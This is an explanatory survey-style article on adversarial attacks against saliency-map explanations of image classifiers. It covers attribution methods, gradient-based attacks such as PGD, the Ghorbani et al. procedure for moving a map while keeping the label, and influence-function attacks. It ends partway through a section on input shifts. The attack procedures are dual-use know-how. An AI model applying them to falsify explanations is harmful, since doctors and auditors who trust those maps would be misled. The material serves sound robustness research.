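# Adversarial attacks on saliency-based explanations of neural networks

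## What are saliency maps and adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog", and a score. A saliency map is a second picture of the same size, in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much the corresponding pixel in the original mattered to the label. An explanation method is a procedure that computes this map from the network and the original picture. If the map for a photograph of a dog is bright over the dog's head and dark over the grass behind it, a person checking the network will probably conclude that it identifies dogs by their heads. If the grass is bright, they have reason to suspect that many dogs in the training photographs stood on lawns, and that the network will do badly with a dog on a sofa.

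People use saliency maps to debug neural networks and to decide how much to rely on them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where a map of the region behind the prediction could help a doctor see the network's weaknesses and compensate for them. A map can only help in this way if it is trustworthy.

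An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a system gives the output they want. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a change too small to notice can make a network label a photograph differently, for example as something other than "dog". *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that such a change can also alter the saliency map while the label stays the same. This second kind of change is an attack on the explanation.

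Saliency maps and adversarial examples can both be computed from the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. This derivative measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the score, so it can be used both to explain a decision and to choose which pixels to change in an attack.

### How explanation methods compute the map

A network takes input features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ (a colour photograph has three per pixel) and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Its last step converts these scores into probabilities. A saliency map is a list of scores $M_1, \dots, M_d$, one for each feature.

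The simplest method takes the gradient:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it for classifiers in general, using the class probability instead of the score. They also kept the sign of each entry, which is positive where increasing the feature makes the class more likely. They tested it on iris flowers, handwritten digits and candidate drug molecules.

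*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended the method to deep image networks. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights are the gradient. The map therefore describes the network in a small neighbourhood of one image and may not hold a little further away. For colour images, the paper keeps the largest of the three gradient magnitudes at each pixel, one per colour channel. The whole calculation takes a single backward pass.

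These maps contained information about where objects are. The same team used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and got 46.4% of the test images wrong with five guesses per image, although their network had learned only from image labels. The winning entry, which had also learned from marked object positions, got 29.9% wrong.

The gradient also has a well-known failing called saturation, in which a feature can be responsible for the whole score and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, the nonlinearity in most image networks of the 2010s. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though the increase in $x$ from 0 produced the entire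 output.

Multiplying by the input is a cheap refinement:

$$M_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input measures how much feature $i$ would contribute if the network were linear. It is exact for a linear model, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, but it doesn't fix saturation, because the product is still zero when the gradient is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes another fault, using a single ReLU that outputs $x - 10$ when $x$ is above 10 and zero otherwise. As $x$ passes 10, its score jumps from 0 to about 10, even though the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues treated this jump as a source of misleading scores, but it is also an early, one-dimensional example of what an attacker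 hopes to find.

**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the way and not only at the end. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

It measures how much feature $i$ contributes to the change in the score as the image fades in from the baseline. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives a feature score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The feature scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

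The drawback is that somebody has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows how much the result depends on this choice, using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The function and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

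**DeepLIFT**, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference but gets by with one backward pass. It records how far each unit's activation lies from its activation on the reference input, and replaces each derivative with a ratio of differences, the multiplier:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}, \qquad M_i = \Delta x_i \cdot m_{\Delta x_i \Delta S_c}$$

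The ratio on the left is the Rescale rule, which handles units with one input, such as a ReLU. A chain rule like the one in calculus multiplies the ratios through the layers. The result measures how much of the score's difference from the reference comes from feature $i$'s difference from the reference. In the saturated example, $1 - x$ inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 while the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio there is ½ even though the derivative is zero. The final score is again 1.

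**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides again, down to the pixels. In its basic form unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $x_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has to hand down. The pixel's final $R_i$ measures its portion of the score, on the principle that no relevance appears or disappears between layers. There are many variants; Dombrowski and colleagues use one for the upper layers that counts positive weights only. The method is less exotic than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, numerical safeguards aside, the original rules amount to gradient times input up to a scale factor, and Sarpong and Commey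 give conditions for a related version: a ReLU network without bias terms, with one rule for all layers.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT and LRP because both methods can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. This happens because the chain rule does not generally hold for ratios of finite differences. Sarpong and Commey report in one table that both methods give such networks the same map, but in another that they do so only conditionally. The conditional verdict is more credible because Sundararajan and colleagues provide a concrete counterexample.

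**Guided backpropagation** is the gradient with a filter. As the signal $R$ travels backwards through a ReLU whose input on the forward pass was $z$, the method lets it through only under two conditions:

$$R_{\text{below}} = R_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

The first condition comes from the ordinary gradient. The second discards every negative signal, so the map measures only influence that reaches the pixel along positive routes. The resulting maps are crisp, but that may be a reason to doubt them. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random values and got maps that looked much the same, which makes such maps poor evidence of what a network has learned.

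**SmoothGrad** computes the gradient for $N$ copies of the input with random noise $\eta_n$ added, and averages:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \eta_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures the typical sensitivity to feature $i$ near the input. $N$ is usually between 10 and 50. Some versions average absolute values instead, which matters in theory because only the signed average estimates the gradient of a smoothed copy of the network.

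Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor **Grad-CAM** work with regions, not pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of channels, each a small grid of activations $a_k[i,j]$ that is high where some learned pattern occurs. CAM adds the grids up:

$$M[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

with $w_{k,c}$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. This measures how much evidence for the class each region holds, but it requires a network in which a single layer of weights connects the averaged channels to the classes. Grad-CAM drops the requirement by taking the average gradient of the class score over channel $k$ as its weight, and then setting negative totals to zero:

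$$M[i,j] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, a_k[i,j]\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k[i,j]}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. Both maps are coarse, and software enlarges them to the size of the photograph.

The remaining methods skip derivatives of the kind above and experiment on the input. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of the picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a patch $p$ the score is

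$$M_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

which measures what the network loses when the patch is missing. A later family searches for the best cover directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, describe one such method, MASK, as the problem

$$\min_{m}\; f_c\big(\phi(x; m)\big) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1$$

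Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $m_i$ is the share of pixel $i$ that stays visible, $\phi(x; m)$ is the photograph with noise replacing the hidden share of each pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise covering a large area. The solution covers a small area without which the network no longer predicts class $c$. Because solving this for every photograph is slow, another method trains a second network to produce the mask in one pass.

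LIME feeds the network many randomly masked copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures the average change in the output from adding that feature, over all possible orders of adding the features.

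Nobody has a correct map to check any of these against. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. They therefore derived a method from properties that any reasonable map should have. Sarpong and Commey are more sceptical and conclude that every method relies on assumptions that its users should state. Their survey also covers transformers, a newer type of network, for which the standard methods are multiplying attention weights through the layers and an extension of LRP. The first attacks targeted the older image networks and the older methods.

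### Changing the label

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, say that research on attacking machine learning began growing rapidly in 2004 and that the first targets were models for text and tables. Szegedy and colleagues made the subject famous in 2013 by finding pairs of images that a person cannot tell apart but a neural network labels differently.

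Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy followed in 2014 with a recipe that needs a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The attack is

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Every feature moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The gradient in this formula is similar to the gradient map, but uses the loss instead of the class score. As long as the weighted-sum approximation holds, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and their individually negligible contributions can together change the label.

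The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 8$ allows each value to move by about 3% of the range. This bound uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest entry. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$) or the number of pixels that differ ($\ell_0$). Ghorbani and colleagues chose $\ell_\infty$ because it tightly controls the change to each feature, and readers can assume this bound in most work on attacking saliency maps of photographs.

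One large step is a blunt instrument, since the gradient at the original photograph soon stops being a good guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of that idea, and Zhang and colleagues write its update as

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(i)}), c_t)\big)\Big)$$

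The starting point $x^{(0)}$ is the original photograph $x_\circ$. In each round, the attacker moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$ for a label of their choice, $c_t$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back into the set $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)$ of pictures within $\varepsilon$ of the original. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. When $\varepsilon = 8$, for example, a pixel value that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, so a step that would take it to 130 is clipped to 128.

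The function $\ell$ in the loop doesn't have to involve labels. If it is replaced with a function that measures how much the saliency map has changed, the same loop attacks the explanation. Most attacks on saliency maps are built on this substitution, although getting a usable gradient out of a ReLU network takes an extra trick.

The formula above describes a targeted attack, which pushes the model toward one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it increases the loss for the correct label instead of decreasing the loss for another. Attacks on saliency maps can also be untargeted, if they ruin the map, or targeted, if they produce a chosen one. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues made a photograph of a dog yield the saliency map of a cat. Targeted attacks on maps are much more useful to someone who wants to give a false explanation of the model's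 decision.

Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches, which are conspicuous pieces of image that cause a misclassification when added to an input. The change need not be invisible, so the patch's area limits the attacker instead of the bound $\varepsilon$. In the extreme case, Su and colleagues changed a label by altering one pixel.

Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked classification by changing as few pixels as possible, and they used a saliency map to choose which ones. Their work is easy to confuse with attacks on saliency-based explanations, but they used the map as a tool for changing the predicted label.

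These attacks differ in what the attacker must know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute any gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This restriction gives limited protection, because an attacker can use the outputs to train a substitute network and attack that. Zhang and colleagues point out that explanations can be attacked in the same way, because the explanation method usually derives from the classifier, so an attacker with a substitute classifier also has a substitute explanation method. They assumed white-box access for their own experiments and left the black-box case for later work.

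### Four outcomes, and how to measure them

With a label and a map in play, a small change to the input can end in four ways.

| | Map stays close to the original | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction kept** | No successful attack; what one would expect of harmless noise | Attack on the explanation |
| **Prediction changed** | Joint attack | Ordinary adversarial example; a joint attack if the attacker also chose the new map |

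An ordinary adversarial example changes the saliency map as well as the prediction, even though the attacker did not plan the change to the map. Some change is natural because explanation methods normally explain the class that the network has just predicted, and that class is now different. This can help defenders. Zhang and colleagues show adversarial photographs whose maps differ so plainly from the original maps that a person comparing the two could catch the attack. They introduced the joint attack, which is designed to remove this safeguard.

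"Prediction kept" can mean two things. Ghorbani and colleagues require that the top label stay the same, which leaves room for the network's confidence in it to shift. Dombrowski and colleagues ask for more, namely that the scores of all the classes remain approximately where they were. The stricter version is harder to detect and makes a stronger case against the explanation, because there is then almost no change in the output for a change in the map to reflect. (An attacker who controls the network itself can also leave the photograph alone and alter the weights, which is model manipulation and a separate threat.)

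"Map changed" needs a number. Ghorbani and colleagues first divide each map by its total, so that only the relative importance of features counts, and then use two measures. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that are still among the $k$ highest after the change. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete order of the features; when there are no ties it is

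$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with values near 0 for orders that have nothing to do with each other. A made-up input with five features shows both at work.

| Feature | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after | $d_i^2$ |
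|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |

The top three features were A, B and C and are now D, B and A. Two of the three remain, so the top-3 intersection is 67%. For $k = 2$ it is 50%, and for $k = 1$ it is zero. The squared rank differences sum to 18, which gives $\rho = 1 - 108/120 = 0.1$, so the new order is almost unrelated to the original. How much damage the attack appears to do therefore depends on which metric a paper reports.

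Dombrowski and colleagues use three other measures to compare maps: the mean squared difference between scores, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the scores, and the structural similarity index, which comes from image processing and compares pictures by local brightness, contrast and pattern. In the example, the mean squared difference is 0.036 and the Pearson correlation is about −0.13. Unlike top-$k$ intersection and rank correlation, the structural similarity index takes account of where pixels lie. If every bright spot in a map moved one pixel to the right, the top-$k$ intersection could fall sharply even though a viewer would see no difference. Rank correlation also gives the thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels in a photograph as much weight as the few that a viewer would notice.

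Low rank correlations between explanations also occur without an attack. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two methods' explanations of the same prediction. Tests of an attack instead compare one method's explanations of two nearly identical inputs, where one would expect a correlation close to 1. Still, if an attack lowers the correlation to 0.4, switching to another explanation method might have lowered it about as much.

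## How did the first attack change a saliency map but not the label?

Ghorbani and colleagues first presented their attack in 2017, at a workshop on machine deception, and published the full study at the AAAI conference in early 2019. One of their main worries was about medical use. Suppose a network labels a tissue image malignant, and a doctor takes a biopsy where the saliency map is bright. A second image that looks the same to people gets the same label, but its map is bright somewhere else. The diagnosis is right both times, so the doctor can't tell from it that the biopsy may be in the wrong place.

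Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile when someone can make a second image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a very different saliency map. They tested random changes as well as optimised ones, because the difference between the two images could come from an attacker or from a bias in the measuring equipment.

### From a goal to an algorithm

The attacker's problem is

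$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x_t),\, I(x_t+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{label}(x_t+\delta) = \text{label}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $I$ is the saliency map, scaled so that its scores add up to 1. $D$ measures how much the two maps differ. The network's weights stay fixed.

Ghorbani and colleagues used three functions for $D$, each of which responds to tiny changes in the scores, so an attacker can follow its gradient. Another natural choice, the number of top-$k$ features that have dropped out of the top $k$, is hard to optimise because it stays the same while the scores shift and then jumps by one when a feature drops out.

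The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the features that mattered most at the start:

$$D = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x)_i$$

where $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features in the original map. In the made-up example with features A to E, the top three scores added up to 0.85 before the change, and the same three features had 0.50 afterwards, so $D$ rose from −0.85 to −0.50. Because the scores always add up to 1, whatever the old favourites lose must turn up elsewhere in the map. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) writes this attack the other way round, with the features that are highest in the altered picture and the scores they had in the original. That captures much the same goal, but the total only moves when one feature displaces another, which brings back the problem with counting.

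The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible:

$$D = \lVert C(x) - C(x_t) \rVert_2, \qquad C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{i,j} \begin{pmatrix} i \\ j \end{pmatrix}$$

$C(x)$ is the average position in the picture, weighted by the scores. If all of a map's weight is in column 50 and half of that weight moves to column 150, the centre moves to column 100. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this objective because the centre of mass often captures a viewer's attention. It misses changes that spread the map out evenly in all directions, because they leave the centre where it was.

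The targeted attack gathers the scores in a region $A$ that the attacker has picked beforehand:

$$D = \sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i$$

This objective was a later addition. The 2017 workshop version by Ghorbani and colleagues has only the top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks.

The same loop serves all of these objectives:

1. Start with the original photograph, $x^0 = x_t$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$: $\;x^p = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x D(x_t, x^{p-1})\big)$.
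3. Clip any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $P$ altered pictures.
5. Throw out the pictures whose label differs from the original, and return the one with the largest $D$ among the rest.

This is projected gradient descent with $D$ in place of the loss for the label. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek simplify step 2 to a step along the gradient of the explanation itself. This conveys the idea but omits $D$, which is needed to reduce the map to one number whose gradient gives a single direction to follow.

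Ghorbani and colleagues ran the loop for $P = 300$ rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$. At that step size, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches a bound of $\varepsilon = 8$ after 16 rounds, so for most of the run the attack searches among pictures already near the limit.

The procedure takes the label into account only in step 5. The earlier steps don't constrain it, so the picture could move into another class and back during the run. The procedure still works because, in deep networks, the direction that changes the map fastest generally differs from the one that changes the class score fastest.

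### Why the attacker needs a smooth copy of the network

Step 2 requires the gradient of $D$. $D$ depends on the saliency map, and for the simplest method the map is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which measures how the slope of the class score changes as the pixels change.

A ReLU network's score doesn't have a useful second derivative. The score is made of flat pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper. Within a piece the slope is constant, so the gradient map is constant too and its derivative is zero. The map changes only at a crease, where it jumps. If the input is in the middle of a piece, an attacker can't use the gradient of $D$ to find which way to move it to change the map.

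The solution, which Ghorbani and colleagues put in a footnote, is to replace each ReLU with softplus while computing the attack:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The slope of a ReLU switches from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. The slope of softplus rises gradually, from 0.27 at $z = -1$ through 0.5 at $z = 0$ to 0.73 at $z = 1$, so softplus has a second derivative everywhere. This second derivative is largest at zero, where a ReLU switches on or off. The attacker can therefore use the smooth network to find nearby points where ReLUs switch and move the input towards them. Far from zero, the two functions are nearly equal (softplus of 5 is 5.007).

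The attacker keeps the trained weights, runs the loop on the smooth network, and then gives the finished picture to the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues found that pictures made on the smooth network also worked on the ReLU network, which was not guaranteed. For a separate analysis, they retrained a small network with softplus, and its accuracy stayed at 73%, which suggests that the swap can be harmless to the classifier.

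They state in a footnote that the gradient of $D$ is zero in ReLU networks. This is exactly true for the gradient map. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so its scores change slightly when a pixel changes, even where the network's gradients are constant. That change comes from the multiplication and doesn't show where the network's gradients will jump.

Dombrowski and colleagues later used softplus to defend against such attacks. According to *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, they made the swap when generating the map, to smooth the surface that an attacker exploits.

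Second derivatives take a lot of computation. To attack integrated gradients, Ghorbani and colleagues approximated the integral with 100 gradients, so 300 rounds take 30,000 gradient calculations per photograph, and the attacker must differentiate through all of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which uses an objective from the same line of work, reports that second-order gradients still make it slow to measure how robust a map is.

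### What happened to the maps

For the main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used SqueezeNet, a compact pretrained image classifier, and drew 512 photographs at random from the ImageNet test images it classified correctly. They attacked three explanation methods: the gradient map, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The baseline for the last two was an image with each colour channel set to its average value everywhere. As a control, they moved every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. They plotted results for $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

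Random changes alone, without any optimisation, changed the maps a lot. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three explanation methods. A cheap camera could plausibly add noise of a similar size.

By comparison, two unrelated rankings of a photograph's roughly 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000, so a map under noise can still be far from arbitrary. Ghorbani and colleagues also saw that random changes largely preserved the overall shape of the maps and disturbed only local pockets. Noise may therefore not mislead someone who reads a map as "the network is looking at the dog's head", but it can mislead someone who reads meaning into individual pixels.

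The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than noise, and about as effective as each other, when measured by top-1,000 intersection or rank correlation. The exact margin over noise is hard to state because the paper gives these averages only as curves. The workshop version describes the maps as changing significantly even at $\varepsilon = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, top-1,000 intersection is also a poor measure for comparing attacks, because noise alone already causes most of the possible drop.

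The shift in a map's centre of mass distinguishes the attacks better. The mass-centre attack, which was built to move the centre of mass, moved it furthest and also changed the maps most visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of the study's three measures, this shift agreed best with their subjective impression of how much a map had changed. They didn't test that impression on a panel of viewers.

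Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack by all three measures, plausibly because each of its scores averages gradients from 100 points between the baseline and the photograph. The attacker therefore has to disturb many of those gradients at once. The method was still vulnerable, and in the opening illustration its map moves to features that a person wouldn't consider relevant.

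The targeted attack needs a region that makes sense in the particular photograph, so Ghorbani and colleagues give a few examples rather than average results, and these can't show how often the attack succeeds. In one example, the network correctly labels a picture "trailer truck". They marked out a cloud above the truck with a program that divides images into patches of similar pixels, then used a change of $\varepsilon = 8$ to move the focus of the map onto the cloud. This worked for all three explanation methods. A person who trusted the map would conclude that the network recognises trucks by the sky, although the label and the visible content of the picture hadn't changed.

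Ghorbani and colleagues report that the attacks never changed the predicted label and did not significantly change the network's confidence. Step 5 of the loop selects for an unchanged label, so the first finding means only that the loop had an image to return for each of the 512 photographs. The claim about confidence has exceptions. In one illustration in the workshop version of their paper, the network labels both the original and the altered picture "hay", one with 66.2% confidence and the other with 99.6%. When the network's output changes that much, some difference between the saliency maps is easier to defend.

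A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Ghorbani and colleagues trained their own network, with six convolutional layers and 73% accuracy, and attacked 750 test pictures. As with ImageNet, both attacks changed the maps more than random noise did, the mass-centre attack moved the centre of mass furthest, and integrated gradients was the most robust method. The maps were more robust than those for ImageNet, which the team attributed to the pictures having fewer pixels.

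That comparison is imperfect. The two experiments used different networks, and the CIFAR-10 experiment measured overlap in the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where two unrelated rankings would share about 10% by chance. Part of the apparent robustness could therefore come from how overlap was measured.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They included it to show that the attack can succeed against a method that isn't directly based on gradients.

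All the ImageNet maps came from a single small network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) tested the top-$k$ attack on other networks, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. It used bounds from 2 to 16 and kept the three original measures, but combined the results for all the bounds into one score, the area under the curve, which avoids comparing curves by eye. It also added the cosine distance between maps, whose range doesn't depend on image size.

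The measures are also still in use. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists top-$k$ intersection and rank correlation among the usual ways to test how sensitive an explanation method is. In February 2019, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) listed the idea that saliency maps are robust among the field's common false beliefs.

### Attacking explanations that point to training examples

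A saliency map explains a prediction by parts of the input, whereas influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, explain it by the training data. They estimate how much the network's loss on a test picture would change if one training picture had been given slightly more weight during training. The user then sees the most influential training pictures, which for the prediction "sunflower" might be other pictures of sunflowers.

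For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_t$, let $g_i$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the network's loss on each of them with respect to the trained weights. The influence is

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\,g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the training example's pull on the weights. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights, and multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test picture.

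Only the first factor depends on the test picture, so an attacker can compute the rest once and reuse it. Ghorbani and colleagues did without the 300-round loop here and took a single step, like the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\nabla_{x_t} \sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_{(i)}, z_t)\Big)$$

The sum covers the three training pictures with the most influence on the original, and the step lowers their combined influence. The step doesn't need softplus because it uses a mixed derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the pixels, which doesn't vanish in a ReLU network.

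Ghorbani and colleagues used a network that tells roses from sunflowers as their test case. They took Inception v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and trained that layer on 1,000 flower pictures. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation pictures. Because they had trained only the last layer on flowers, they computed influences for its weights alone, which kept $H$ small enough to invert exactly.

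They then attacked 200 test pictures. At $\varepsilon = 8$, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training pictures stayed in the top 5. The influences of the training pictures before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise changed the influences much less than it had changed saliency maps, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 even at $\varepsilon \approx 10$. The network's confidence also changed little in this experiment, by less than 5% on average at the highest noise level.

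For one picture of a sunflower, the most influential training pictures showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, the network was even more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training pictures were now of pink and red roses. For one picture of a rose, Ghorbani and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.98 between the training pictures' influences before and after the attack. The ranking had almost completely reversed, so the training pictures that had supported the prediction most now counted most against it.

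So switching from saliency maps to explanations based on training examples does not avoid the problem. The experiment used only two classes and one trainable layer, and it does not show how influence functions behave when the whole network is trained on the data.

### Was it the first?

Baniecki and Biecek write that, to the best of their knowledge, the study by Ghorbani and colleagues was the first to mention and propose an adversarial attack on explanation methods. They date papers by conference presentation rather than first appearance online, which places this one at the AAAI conference held from 27 January to 1 February 2019. The preprint is from October 2017, and ordering the papers by preprint date would still put it before the attacks by Zhang and colleagues (2018) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019).

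The claim also depends on what counts as an attack. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge earlier work on the worst-case robustness of explanations and their sensitivity to input changes. They also mention the random-weight tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but treat all of this as related work. They credit Ghorbani and colleagues with a procedure that searches for a small change to the input which alters the explanation but keeps the predicted class.

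However, Baniecki and Biecek's survey does not independently confirm which attack came first, because they collected papers from major conferences and journals starting with Ghorbani and colleagues, and then followed the citations from there. This made them more likely to miss an earlier attack than a later one.

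## Can an attacker choose what the explanation shows?

Ghorbani and colleagues could shift a saliency map's focus to a region they chose, such as the cloud above a truck. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation for a handwritten digit, though they had to adjust the network as well as the input. Dombrowski and colleagues changed only the input, altering photographs so that each produced the saliency map of a different photograph they had chosen.

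### A shift that the network cancels out

The paper by Kindermans and colleagues appeared in November 2017, the month after the first preprint by Ghorbani and colleagues. It starts from an ordinary step in preparing data, choosing the range of pixel values. Software can store the pixels of a greyscale picture as numbers from 0 to 1, or subtract 1 from each so that they run from −1 to 0. A network built for one encoding works just as well with the other after a correction to its first layer.

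Each unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$ before its ReLU. The bias $b$ is a constant that the unit adds whatever the input is. Suppose that every input gains the same vector $m$. Changing the bias to $b' = b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift:

$$w^\top (x + m) + b' = w^\top x + w^\top m + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the network's output for every picture is unchanged. A network with a single weighted sum, weights (2, −1) and a shift of (0, 3) illustrates the effect on the explanation.

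| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
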